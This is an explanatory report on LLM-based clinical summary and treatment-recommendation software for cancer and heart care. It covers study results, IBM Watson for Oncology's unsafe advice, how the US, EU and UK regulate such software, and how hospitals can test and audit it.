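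In *Exploring the Future of AI in Clinical Collaboration*, Li, Hall and colleagues (2026) watched 16 oncologists prepare cases with the orchestrator and with Copilot, Microsoft's general assistant. The oncologists were more willing to adopt the orchestrator than Copilot. With both systems, they were often overconfident in the summaries but skeptical of the AI's treatment recommendations.

The oncologists' skepticism about treatment proposals is welcome, but they are well equipped to judge these from their own knowledge. They placed the most trust in the summaries, which were the hardest output for them to check by eye because they didn't know what was in the chart until they read it. Links to sources and displays of the agents' steps did not align their trust with what the systems could do. Several of the researchers helped develop the orchestrator, so they had little reason to exaggerate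 this problem.

Northside Hospital in the US state of Georgia piloted a summary tool in routine work. The published account, *AI in oncology* (2025), comes from Roche, the tool's vendor. It reports that clinicians summarized 100 real cases over two months and that the time per case fell from 20–30 minutes to 10–15 minutes. This result appears to be the source of the 40 to 50 percent time saving that Roche advertises.

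Roche says the change saves 15 to 21 hours a week across the hospital's 60 to 85 weekly cases. That requires saving 15 minutes on every case, the top of the range. At 10 minutes per case, the hospital would save 10 to 14 hours a week.

The safety evidence from Northside is much thinner. The evaluators interviewed nurse clinicians, a coordinator and a manager, who described occasional misread cancer stages, rare invented facts and missing details. Roche calls these challenges minor and gives no counts, but a misread stage is serious if it changes whether a surgeon operates. Interviews can also only reveal errors that somebody noticed.

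Stanford's researchers are developing a more automated replacement for their current workflow. The system, described by Kiiskinen and colleagues, reads the whole record once and stores it in two linked layers. One layer keeps the documents as the hospital filed them. The other merges repeated mentions of an event, such as an operation, into one entry dated by when the event happened rather than when it was written down. This design addresses two common faults in LLM summaries: misdated events and old errors that are given more weight because they have been copied. The system needs to update the stored timeline whenever a new or amended report arrives, or it will keep the superseded result.

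The system got 96.4 percent of entries right when tested on 15 items, including tumor type, past surgery and allergies, for 1,180 patients. If errors were independent, about 58 percent of patients would have all 15 items correct (0.964¹⁵). Filling in 15 known fields is easier than deciding what belongs in a summary, so this result doesn't show that the system is better than Microsoft's.

The Oxford team that built three agents on Microsoft's orchestrator will first compare the agents' output with expert decisions on anonymous cases, then use the system in simulated meetings. The University of Oxford says further studies are needed before anyone can consider the tool safe enough for clinical practice.

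### Advice to a working tumor board

A tumor board in Mainz, Germany, saw LLM recommendations for its current patients and could change its plans in response. Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) enrolled 17 patients with head and neck cancer for the study, *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*. They used two small open models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which ran on an ordinary laptop so that no patient data left the hospital.

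Each model received the information that doctors had submitted to register the case, including scan and pathology reports, earlier treatment and the question for the board. The researchers instructed each model to follow German guidelines first but didn't supply them, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training.

The board discussed each patient as usual, without knowing which cases the models had processed. Its members saw the two recommendations only after the board had decided. The ethics committee required this order and allowed the board to change its plan only if a model had raised something that the board had overlooked or misjudged.

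The board changed one of the 17 plans. Gemma flagged an incidental finding on a patient's CT scan that nobody had followed up, and the board added a note about the missing examination. With so few patients, the true share of plans that the models could improve might be anywhere from near zero to 29 percent. The study doesn't report what the examination found.

| | Gemma 3 12B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
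| Agreed with the board on whether to aim for a cure | 16 of 17 (94%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Put the same treatment first | 6 of 17 (35%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Named the board's full first-line treatment at any priority | 10 of 17 (59%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Members' ratings that saw a way to improve the decision | 28 of 93 (30%) | 19 of 83 (23%) |
| Members' ratings that saw a possible hazard | 25 of 93 (27%) | 14 of 83 (17%) |

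Gemma's 94 percent agreement with the board on whether to aim for a cure is the least informative figure in the table. The board aimed to cure 15 of the 17 patients, so a program that always answered "cure" would have agreed in 88 percent of cases. Choosing the first-line treatment is a harder test, and both models failed it for most patients. Several board members rated each case, and the hazard figures are shares of those ratings, so the 27 percent figure doesn't mean that 27 percent of patients received hazardous advice. The members also knew their own earlier decisions, which may have made them rate differing recommendations more harshly.

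Their comments describe some serious mistakes. The models sometimes ignored clearly documented earlier radiotherapy. They mistook an examination under anesthesia, in which surgeons only took samples, for an operation that had failed to remove the whole tumor. They recommended further treatment after surgery for patients with no risk factors and omitted it for others who had them. The gpt-oss model also strongly favored PET-CT scans, and for five patients it required one before recommending anything else.

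Larger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The software's default limit of 4,096 tokens, or at most about 3,000 words, may also have contributed. The researchers kept this limit, which covers the patient's information and the model's answer together, and don't report whether any cases exceeded it. A hospital that runs its own model should check whether its cases fit within the limit, since a long pathology report could leave no room for details of earlier treatment.

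Asking the board to decide first protects patients from automation bias, but it gives up most of the time savings. Preparing a case took about 15 minutes, including the doctor's usual check of the submission, and discussing the output took a few minutes more. The method therefore suits software that looks for omissions better than software meant to speed up decisions. Omissions are common enough to justify checking for them. British boards postpone 7 percent of cases because information is missing, according to a review cited by the University of Oxford. A model that found the gap before the meeting could prevent some of those delays, and a doctor could verify each warning by looking for one document.

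Buhr and colleagues estimate that a future study would need 240 patients to detect a difference in how often the two models could improve a board's decision.

### IBM's Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology is the best-known attempt to sell treatment recommendations to hospitals. After its Watson computer won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM promised that Watson would transform whole industries. In 2012, IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer center in New York, agreed that the center's doctors would train a version for cancer. The product ranked treatments for a patient in green (recommended), orange (possible alternatives) and red (not recommended).

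The news site STAT found that Watson's cancer treatment advice came from the preferences of a small group of doctors, although IBM executives had told customers that it drew on data from real patients. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, which republished STAT's first investigation, describes three specialists and five engineers meeting to decide Watson's advice on bladder cancer. The doctors had to choose a color rating for treatments even in the many situations where there was no good evidence.

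Watson also searched the medical literature, but only to find support for the treatment its training had already selected. A South Korean surgeon said it sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose breast cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. It cited a study of patients whose cancer had spread there, and couldn't explain the choice.

Hospitals outside the United States also reported problems with Watson. Doctors at a Danish hospital agreed with it in only about 33 percent of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy it. In South Korea, the national insurance system didn't cover the breast cancer treatment that Watson recommended most often. Some other hospitals reported agreement as high as 96 percent for certain cancers, and doctors in India and Taiwan said that Watson saved them time.

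Doctors at a Mongolian hospital with no cancer specialists followed Watson's suggestions almost every time. The manager who ran the program in Thailand, whose company owned most of the Mongolian hospital, considered this a great success. The patients may well have received better care than a generalist alone could have given them, but no one at the hospital had the expertise to recognize a bad recommendation.

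STAT later saw parts of two internal IBM presentations from June and July 2017. The presentations described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" identified by IBM's specialists and customers, according to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). For each cancer, one or two doctors had trained the system on invented patients. The training set had 635 cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer, and nobody had used statistics to decide how many were enough.

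In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy and the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding and that doctors shouldn't give it to patients with severe bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed that this was a system test and that no real patient had received the advice.

The cancer center also defended the use of invented patients. It argued that treatment changes quickly, so a system trained on old records learns outdated care, and that invented cases can cover more options. This is a fair point, and it applies to any model trained on past tumor board decisions. But invented cases need testing against real ones, and according to the presentations, IBM had designed its concordance studies "in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". The presentations also included a warning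 that a rigorous study could embarrass the company and hurt its business.

IBM replied that it had released 11 updates in the previous year and added national guidelines. Fortune (2018) quotes the company as calling the report "not an accurate or timely representation" and saying that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products. IBM discontinued Watson for Oncology in 2020, according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall*, which summarizes New York Times reporting. Lohr (2021) wrote in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* that by 2021 IBM had adopted more modest goals for the technology.

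A separate project at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had already failed after more than three years and about $60 million. Its leader, Lynda Chin, said that teaching a machine to read medical records, with their abbreviations, errors and different writing styles, was much harder than anyone had expected. Today's LLMs have made far more progress on reading records than on some of Watson's other problems.

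| Fault in Watson for Oncology | Current software |
|---|---|
| Reproduced a few doctors' preferences | Models that learn from one hospital's board decisions can do the same |
| Needed slow updating by hand | Rule trees still do; an LLM can take in a new guideline at once but may fall back on old advice |
| Cited studies of different kinds of patients | LLMs can also misapply a genuine source |
| Had trouble reading notes | Much better, though important omissions remain |
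| Relied on agreement with doctors as evidence | Still common |

One clear advantage of current products over Watson is that a hospital can ask to see the documents and guideline behind each recommendation. Watson's customers often didn't know whose opinions they were getting, and some thought they were consulting doctors from around the world.

### Reports of harm to patients

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, has an entry alleging that Watson for Oncology harmed oncologists and cancer patients. The STAT report behind the entry says that the internal documents don't mention any harm to patients. Fortune wrote that no patients were harmed, but those documents can't establish that either. Watson is therefore a documented case of unsafe recommendations, with no confirmed injury.

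The database relies heavily on press reports, which are a poor way to find medical injuries. Device recalls, reports to regulators and safety investigations could include cases that no journalist has covered. But all of these sources depend on somebody first suspecting the software.

In the HER2 case, for example, the woman would receive a recognized treatment for the cancer described in her summary. If the cancer returned three years later, her doctors would probably attribute this to the disease, since some cancers return even after the best treatment. The treatment decision would be recorded as the tumor board's. To discover the software's role, someone would have to find the amended report, compare it with the old summary and know which version of the software had produced that summary.

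An injury caused by the software becomes public only if a doctor recognizes that the treatment was wrong, traces the mistake to the software and reports it, and somebody publishes the report. If each of these four steps happened half the time, the public would learn of one injury in 16. The true rate is unknown, and it may be much lower for omissions.

In most of the pilots, the software also had little chance to harm patients. Mayo used old cases, Oxford planned simulated meetings, and the Mainz board made its decisions before seeing the software's advice. Northside used its tool in routine work, but its pilot covered only 100 cases. Even if evaluators had followed all 100 patients and found no injuries, the true injury rate could have been as high as about 3 percent.

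Watson's faults became public because journalists saw IBM's internal slides. In the ALERT trial, researchers could see the higher death rate in the alert group only because they had counted deaths in both groups, though the alerts may not have caused the difference. A single hospital that switched on the same alerts for all its patients would have had no comparison group and probably no reason to file a report.

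## What regulators require

In the United States, the checks on pathway software depend on whether it is legally a medical device. If it is, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may require evidence before the vendor can sell it, and the vendor normally has to report injuries afterward. If it isn't, neither rule applies. The European Union treats most software that advises on treatment as a device, so the same product may need an outside check there but not in the United States.

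### The US test for decision support

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA explains its current interpretation of that law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance it issued on January 6 and reissued with a small correction on January 29. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) still treated the guidance as current in November. The guidance is not binding, but it describes which products FDA intends to regulate.

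Software for clinicians falls outside the definition only if it meets all four criteria in the law.

| Criterion | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does not analyze medical images, signals or patterns | Reads a radiologist's report of a BI-RADS 4 lesion | Measures a tumor on a CT scan |
| 2. Works with medical information about the patient or from accepted sources | Uses a diagnosis, a laboratory result or a guideline | Uses genetic data with no established relevance to the question |
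| 3. Supports a clinician's decision with recommendations | Ranks several drugs for a confirmed cancer | Gives one specific treatment instruction, or advises patients directly |
| 4. Lets the clinician independently review the basis for the recommendation | Names the guideline and shows how the patient matches it | Does not disclose what data it used, or supports an urgent decision |

Under the first criterion, two products that give identical advice can be classified differently because they read different data. Software that lists lung cancer drugs need not be a device if a doctor enters the result of an authorized EGFR mutation test, but it is a device if it reads the file of genetic variants from the sequencing machine. Similarly, an alert that takes the heart valve area from a written ultrasound report and attaches the guideline looks much like FDA's examples of unregulated software,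 but a program that measures the valve on the ultrasound image is a device.

For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the vendor state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the data it needs. FDA also recommends that the vendor describe in plain language how the software works and how well it performed in validation. The output should show what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing data. A vendor can use other methods if they let the clinician review the basis for the advice.

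FDA thinks a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time for this review, so software meant for such decisions fails the fourth criterion. For example, FDA treats a prediction of a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours much more strictly than a prediction of long-term risk. FDA used to count urgency against software under the third criterion too. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, explains that urgency now counts only under the fourth. The change makes little practical difference because software has to meet all four criteria.

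Most decisions about cancer and narrowed heart valves take days or weeks, so pathway software will usually meet regulators' urgency criterion. But a tumor board may still spend only five minutes reviewing a decision that can wait a week.

The main change this year concerns software that gives a single recommendation. A list of options meets the third criterion, but a single specific output fails it, because FDA reads the law as covering software that informs the clinician's choice without directing it. When a patient has only one sensible option, a vendor could therefore avoid regulation by adding a worse one to the list. FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, a policy known as enforcement discretion. The software is still legally a device, and FDA could change its policy without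 a new law.

### Three versions of one product

Suppose a vendor sells breast cancer software in three versions. The first reads the radiology and pathology reports and lists the treatments the guideline allows. The second also analyzes the scan or the biopsy slide. The third reads only the reports, but it recommends one treatment and predicts the patient's chance of surviving five years.

| Version | Criterion it fails | Position in the United States |
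|---|---|---|
| Reads reports, lists options | None, if the doctor can review the basis | Not a device |
| Also analyzes the scan or slide | 1 | A device that FDA intends to regulate |
| Gives one recommendation and a predicted outcome | 3 | A device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met |

Clinical pathway software can easily become a medical device if the vendor discloses too little. FDA gives the example of software that reads a patient's record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the decision isn't urgent. But the software doesn't adequately disclose which information it uses or which variables influenced its advice, and the vendor doesn't give enough detail about the training and validation data. The software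 is a device because the doctor can't judge the basis for its list.

This could be a problem for vendors that build on another company's LLM. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports the FDA's concern that there is often little information about such models' training data or design. A vendor that doesn't know what data its model was trained on can't describe that data to a doctor. The vendor can still show which reports and guideline the software used, but it is unclear whether that would be enough for an LLM.

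The second version counts as a device as soon as it measures a tumor or grades a slide. The vendor may be able to avoid this by leaving the image analysis to another company. FDA generally counts the results of an authorized device as medical information if the hospital uses the device as its labeling requires. The other company's authorized product could therefore measure the tumor, and the pathway software could read the measurement as text. The patient would get the same recommendation from the same scan, but the software that produced it would no longer be a device.

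The third version is the hardest to classify. Software that predicts an outcome can still qualify for enforcement discretion. FDA's examples include software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, based on the patient's characteristics and published evidence. If the same software also used medical images, FDA would regulate it. A vendor may also have trouble qualifying if the prediction comes from a source that FDA doesn't consider well understood and accepted, which might include a private collection of one hospital's past tumor board decisions.

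The bigger difficulty is deciding when only one option is clinically appropriate. FDA gives examples, such as software that assigns a patient with chronic back pain either to conservative care or to a surgeon, but no method for deciding. Cancer and heart specialists often disagree about which option is appropriate. Software that always displays one recommendation will sometimes be displaying one of several reasonable options, so the same program would qualify for enforcement discretion with some patients and not with others.

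FDA's test also sorts products more by the type of data they use than by the harm they could cause. In the HER2 case, the software read only text, and its mistake could have denied a woman an effective drug. If it had listed several treatments, left out HER2-targeted therapy and linked to the first pathology report, it could have matched the first version in the table, which FDA would not have reviewed before sale. A program that measured the same woman's tumor would have been a regulated device, even if its measurements were correct.

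### Who tests the whole product

A single product can combine functions that FDA reviews with functions that it does not. FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) states that FDA reviews only the functions that are devices and need review. FDA does not regulate the other functions just because the vendor sells them in the same product, but it may assess how they affect the device function. FDA's clearance of the device function does not extend to the rest of the product.

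The direction of data flow therefore matters. Suppose the text-reading part selects which lesion the image-reading part measures. A mistake in the text would spoil the measurement, so FDA can examine the connection. Now suppose the text-reading part receives the measurement and uses it to choose a guideline branch. The law lets FDA assess how the unregulated text-reading part affects the image-reading device, but does not address the reverse. If the software confuses centimeters with millimeters after the measurement leaves the image-reading part, the mistake may fall outside FDA's review.

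FDA expects vendors to assess and document how the other functions affect the device, even when they find no effect, and its inspectors can ask to see the records. It also advises vendors to keep the functions separate in the software where possible. Separation makes each function easier to review and can stop a fault from spreading. But pathway software exists to combine findings, so the vendor can't separate the recommendation from the data it depends on.

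Neither the 2016 law nor FDA's guidance on these products requires an outside body to test the whole process from raw records to recommendation when the last step is not a device. A good vendor will test its whole product anyway. If the image reader and the pathway software come from different companies, though, the vendors may never have tested them together, and the hospital may be the first to do so, on its own patients.

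Whether software legally counts as a device also affects what happens after an injury. Makers of low-risk devices must normally follow rules on registration, manufacturing quality and reporting of harmful events, even if the devices need no review before sale. Vendors of software that isn't a device have none of these duties, and FDA does not intend to enforce them for products under its enforcement discretion. The health secretary can bring an excluded type of software back under device law by finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, after giving notice and inviting comments. But the evidence would have to come from hospitals, researchers or journalists, because the vendor has no duty to report harmful events.

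### Generative AI and federal disclosure rules

FDA is considering separate methods for devices built on generative AI, which includes LLMs. FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on August 18 and asked for comments. The paper is not guidance and does not commit FDA to any action.

According to Mondaq, the paper proposes to rate risk on two scales, one for how independently the software acts, from only informing to acting on its own, and one for how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A tool that gives a risk score would face lighter regulation than one that strongly recommends an action. For most pathway software, the seriousness of an error will matter more than independence, because the software usually acts through a clinician but advises on surgery and cancer drugs.

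FDA also suggests testing these products somewhat as medical schools test doctors, because nobody can try every possible input. The vendor would first run benchmarks of medical knowledge, safety, communication and the ability to handle new cases. It would then have to show that the product works in real or realistic conditions. It could do this with past patients' data, a silent trial or, where the risk justifies it, a prospective study. Requiring this second stage would be useful, because models in Berlin did much worse when they received original reports instead of prepared summaries. But the tests would apply only to devices, so the first version of the breast cancer software could skip both stages.

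A separate federal rule, HTI-1, covers electronic health record systems with federal certification. The US health department finalized it in December 2023. From January 2025, it required these systems to give users certain details about predictive tools that the record vendor supplies, such as a tool's purpose, training data and validation results. The requirement applies whether or not the tool is a medical device, so it could fill part of the gap that FDA leaves. In December 2025 the department proposed to remove these requirements for AI tools as part of a wider deregulation. A hospital would need to check whether the repeal is final before relying on the rule, but it can write the same disclosures into its contract either way.

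Even the full rule would not have prevented the HER2 error, because it lets doctors see how developers built and tested a model but not whether the model has read the patient's latest pathology report.

### Device law and the AI Act in Europe

EU device law has no equivalent of the American exclusion for software that lets a doctor review its reasoning. AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi* explains that software which provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment currently falls into at least class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, and into a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. The vendor of software in class IIa or above needs a certificate from a notified body, an organization that a national government has designated to check devices. All three versions of the breast cancer software would probably need a certificate.

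The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence from 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI devices that need a notified body's check. The vendor must use training and test data that are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. The system must keep logs automatically, and the vendor must design it so that a person can oversee it, understand its limits and override it. The Act names automation bias as something this person should be aware of. Hospitals must assign competent people to oversight and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

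Logs could help investigators trace errors. If the log in the HER2 case showed which documents the software had retrieved, an investigator could see that the amended report was missing. But if the woman's cancer returned three years later, a hospital that kept logs for only six months would already have deleted the evidence.

None of these duties applies to pathway software yet. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that amendments to the Act, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates for the rules on high-risk systems as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI in products such as medical devices, which originally had until August 2027.

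The duties may change again before they start. On December 16, 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the device regulations, COM(2025) 1023 (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*). It would classify software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the output influences care. Class I, the lowest, would become the default, and vendors can declare that class I software meets the rules without a notified body. AboutPharma reports that software for serious or critical conditions would stay in the higher classes. Cancer and severe valve disease are serious, so most pathway software should still need an outside check, although a vendor might argue that a tool that only summarizes records has little influence on care.

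Other parts of the proposal would affect pathway software more. Certificates, which now expire after five years, would have no fixed expiry date, and notified bodies would carry out periodic reviews based on risk. Routine audits would take place every two years unless there were signs of trouble. Relying on such signs works well for a pacemaker that stops, but less well for software that omits a test result, because the harm may look like the normal course of the disease.

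On December 3, 2026, the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform of the EU's device rules by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report from Calea Europeană. The full Parliament was due to vote in its session of December 14 to 17. Parliament then has to negotiate the final text with the EU's national governments, so the current rules still apply.

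The committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both the AI Act and device law, and to have the Commission write AI rules for medical devices in secondary legislation. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. Merging the overlapping rules is sensible, but the new ones are not yet settled, so a hospital that buys pathway software today can't know exactly which AI duties it will have in August 2028.

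The reform could widen the definition of clinical data, which vendors use to show that a device is safe, to include published studies that have not yet been peer reviewed. This change deserves more attention from hospitals. Evidence would reach regulators faster, but preprints can contain discrepancies that a competent peer reviewer should catch, such as the conflicting harm rates in Liu and colleagues' paper. If preprints count, notified bodies will have to find these discrepancies themselves.

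### The position in the United Kingdom

The UK left the EU before the current European device rules took effect, and Great Britain's device law is still based on regulations from 2002. These follow an older European system, under which a lot of decision software falls into the lowest class and needs no outside certificate. The regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

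Recent MHRA work has focused on which software counts as a medical device. Arnold & Porter reports that in July the agency published guidance on software that listens to consultations and updated its guidance on digital mental health tools. The agency also published more results from its AI Airlock, a program in which it works with makers of AI products on regulatory problems. The results describe the difficulty of deciding whether a product is a device, defining its purpose and regulating it as it changes.

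Pathway software that starts by summarizing records may later suggest treatments, and the vendor may replace the underlying model without changing anything the doctor sees. A British hospital should therefore ask the vendor for the product's device class and exact intended purpose, and ask again after each major update.

### Whether any rule covers conflicting sources

Neither FDA's guidance nor the AI Act specifies what vendors' software must do when two reports about a patient contradict each other. Neither requires the software to detect a superseded report, show both results or defer.

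FDA's advice on the fourth criterion comes closest to addressing a scan and a biopsy that disagree. It recommends telling the clinician about "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values" and basing the software's recommendations on inputs that don't omit material information. A vendor could reasonably read this as a reason to flag the disagreement. But each report may be complete and contain ordinary values, so software could follow the advice literally without comparing the two.

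In the EU, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. This requirement could cover contradictory records, but the Act does not specify how the software should respond to them. Its rules on data quality mostly concern the data that developers use to train and test a model. Hospitals have a more limited duty to ensure that the data they enter are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A superseded HER2 report would arguably meet that standard, because it is relevant and about the right patient.

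Regulators could fill this gap by requiring the vendor to state which conflicts its software detects and how it handles each one. They could also require the vendor to publish test results for a few common conflicts, such as those caused by an amended pathology report. Doctors would still decide the medical question of which result to trust.

### The dispute over lighter rules

Supporters of lighter rules argue that regulation can also harm patients by delaying useful tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), sent to the FDA in October, that poorly designed rules could delay access and discourage investment. It supports the FDA's two risk scales but wants the new framework to exclude software that falls outside the legal definition of a device. The European health commissioner, Oliver Várhelyi,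 made a similar case at a conference in Ireland, where he said that unpredictable certification, rising costs and paperwork can delay new devices and threaten the supply of existing ones, according to Calea Europeană's *Comisarul european pentru sănătate*.

A long review before sale can keep useful software from patients. The valve alerts led to more valve replacements in the trial by Tanguturi and colleagues, and a long review of such a simple tool would have delayed it for little benefit. Guidelines also change often. If every change required a new approval, software might keep recommending outdated treatment while the vendor waited.

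Another argument is that doctors already use their professional judgment when they consult textbooks, journals and colleagues without asking FDA, and they remain responsible for the decision. Software that lists guideline options and shows its sources would then be a faster textbook. The argument is good when the software is a rule tree that a doctor can follow from start to finish. It is weaker when an LLM has selected 20 facts from 400 notes, because the doctor can't check the selection without reading the notes.

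The case against lighter rules is that they depend on the clinician's review, which may not work. FDA warns of automation bias, though mainly in urgent decisions. The physicians in Qazi's first experiment did much worse when the advice was wrong, even though their decisions were not urgent.

FDA's fourth criterion requires only that software be intended to let a clinician review the basis for a recommendation. The vendor doesn't have to show that clinicians do so, or that they catch mistakes when they do. FDA says only that some developers may need usability testing. If software made harmful recommendations at Gemini 2.5's rate in bowel cancer and doctors caught half of them, they would still miss 11 or 12 per 1,000 patients, and the software could still meet the criterion.

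There are options between full device review and none. Software that follows a published guideline and shows every step can reasonably stay outside device law. A vendor that avoids regulation because a doctor will check an LLM's output should have to show that doctors can catch its mistakes. It could give a few dozen clinicians real cases with planted errors, including an amended report that the software has missed, and publish how many they catch. The test would take weeks and cost far less than a clinical trial.

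## Oversight inside the hospital

Regulators let vendors decide how their software handles reports that contradict each other, so hospitals have to set up their own checks. Professional and accreditation bodies now publish a good deal of advice on AI, but most of it covers AI in general or AI that reads images. Hospitals have to adapt it to software that combines the work of several departments.

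The broadest American guidance is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which brings together health systems, companies and patient groups. It advises hospitals to put someone in charge of AI, test products on local data, monitor them and report safety events. CHAI (2026) published more detailed playbooks in May, and the Joint Commission then launched a voluntary certification. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health announced that it was the first hospital network to earn it (*HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI*, 2026). Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* explains that the program certifies organizations, not products, so a certified hospital could still be using poor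 pathway software.

Radiologists have the most specific guidance. In *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026), the American College of Radiology announced that it had approved the parameter, which it wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. Pathologists are further behind. Hanna, Olson and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Recommendations for Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning in Pathology* that laboratories had no formal guidelines for validating such systems. Albert (2025) reported in *Working out AI validation and implementation* that the College of American Pathologists was drafting a guide, and that laboratories should test even FDA-approved products. For cancer doctors, ESMO (2025) released its first recommendations on LLMs, prepared by 20 experts.

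### Before the software goes live

A hospital can start by testing the software on its own old cases, which should include original reports and known conflicts. ACR advises practices to agree on acceptable performance before they test, which makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing result. A *JAMA* viewpoint, *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), also advises hospitals to ask the vendor for its data on bias and a model card, a standard summary of what a product does and how its developers tested it.

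The next step is silent running, in which the software processes live cases but the treating clinicians don't see its output. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) places this step before a small pilot. The Joint Commission guidance doesn't mention silent running.

To see the effect of late and amended reports, the hospital has to look at each case twice. It should save the recommendation as it stood at the board meeting, then check the record again six weeks later. Repeat HER2 tests can take up to five weeks, so an earlier check would miss some changes.

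If the software finds a positive biopsy that the board has overlooked, the hospital can't withhold the finding for the sake of the test. Someone outside the treating team should therefore read the output before the patient's treatment starts and phone the doctor about anything urgent.

CHAI also offers a tool for rating risk, but it gives pathway software contradictory ratings. One scale rates a product as high risk if a professional uses it as part of a broader clinical judgment. Another rates it as low risk if an expert always reviews the output before anyone acts on it. Pathway software usually fits both descriptions. A hospital should use the higher rating, because the experiments on automation bias show how often experts miss the software's mistakes.

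### How many clean cases are enough

The 3/n rule used for the concordance studies also shows how long a silent run should be. If the software's true rate of serious errors is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n clean cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule gives the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A hospital therefore needs 300 clean cases to rule out a rate above 1 percent. At Basel's pace of 15 to 20 prostate patients a week, this would take 15 to 20 weeks. HemaGuide's silent trial had 64 cases, so even a perfect result could not have ruled out a rate of nearly 5 percent.

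One serious error in 300 cases raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6 percent. To bring it back to 1 percent, the hospital would have to extend the trial to about 475 cases with no second error. Even a fairly good product, with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 300 cases without a serious error. The hospital should decide beforehand whether one error means rejection or a longer trial.

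Reviewers can also miss errors. If they notice only half of the serious ones, finding none in 300 cases rules out only a serious error rate above 2 percent. Reading the 300 charts to find omissions would take 25 to 60 hours at 5 to 12 minutes per patient, the preparation time the Basel urologist gave, but 450 to 750 hours at the rate Microsoft cites. A small hospital may have to share the work with others that use the same product, though each would still need to review some of its own cases.

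### Versions, audits and a stop rule

Once the software is in use, a hospital has to know when it changes. ACR advises practices to keep an inventory of their AI products with the version, test results and monitoring data for each, and to give users more training after every new version. For pathway software, the version record should cover the LLM, the instructions it receives, the edition of each guideline and the connections to hospital systems. Microsoft's test showed how much the instructions alone can matter. A new laboratory system could also stop sending amended reports to the software, even if the vendor has changed nothing.

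After each update, the hospital can rerun about 100 old cases with superseded reports, wrong-side documents or missing tests, because reviewing another 300 cases every time isn't practical. This should catch known faults that return, while regular audits check for new ones.

ACR also recommends logging when clinicians accept, reject or override AI output. A low override rate may mean that the software is good or that clinicians are not checking its output, so auditors should compare a random sample of accepted recommendations with the original records.

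ACR's registry, Assess-AI, compares the output of imaging products with radiologists' reports. It covers tasks such as detecting bleeding in the brain and measuring breast density, but not treatment recommendations. A radiologist who has already seen the AI's answer may repeat its mistake in the report, which the registry would count as agreement.

If monitoring finds a problem, someone needs the authority to switch the software off. ACR advises practices to decide who has that authority, but its specific examples of when to stop all concern children, so a hospital that treats adults with cancer or heart disease has to write its own rule for when to stop.

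One possible rule is to audit 50 random cases a month and pause recommendations if reviewers find two or more serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is 1 percent, the audit would trigger a pause by chance in about 9 percent of months, or roughly once a year. If the rate has risen to 5 percent, it would trigger a pause in 72 percent of months. The hospital shouldn't wait for a second error if the first has harmed a patient or the software has used another patient's document.

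A stop rule is useful only if staff can work without the software. The ACR recommends planning for outages, and a hospital could go further by preparing one meeting by hand every few months.

| Measure | Published guidance | Proposal that goes further |
|---|---|---|
| Local testing | Joint Commission and CHAI; ACR | Use original records that contain known conflicts |
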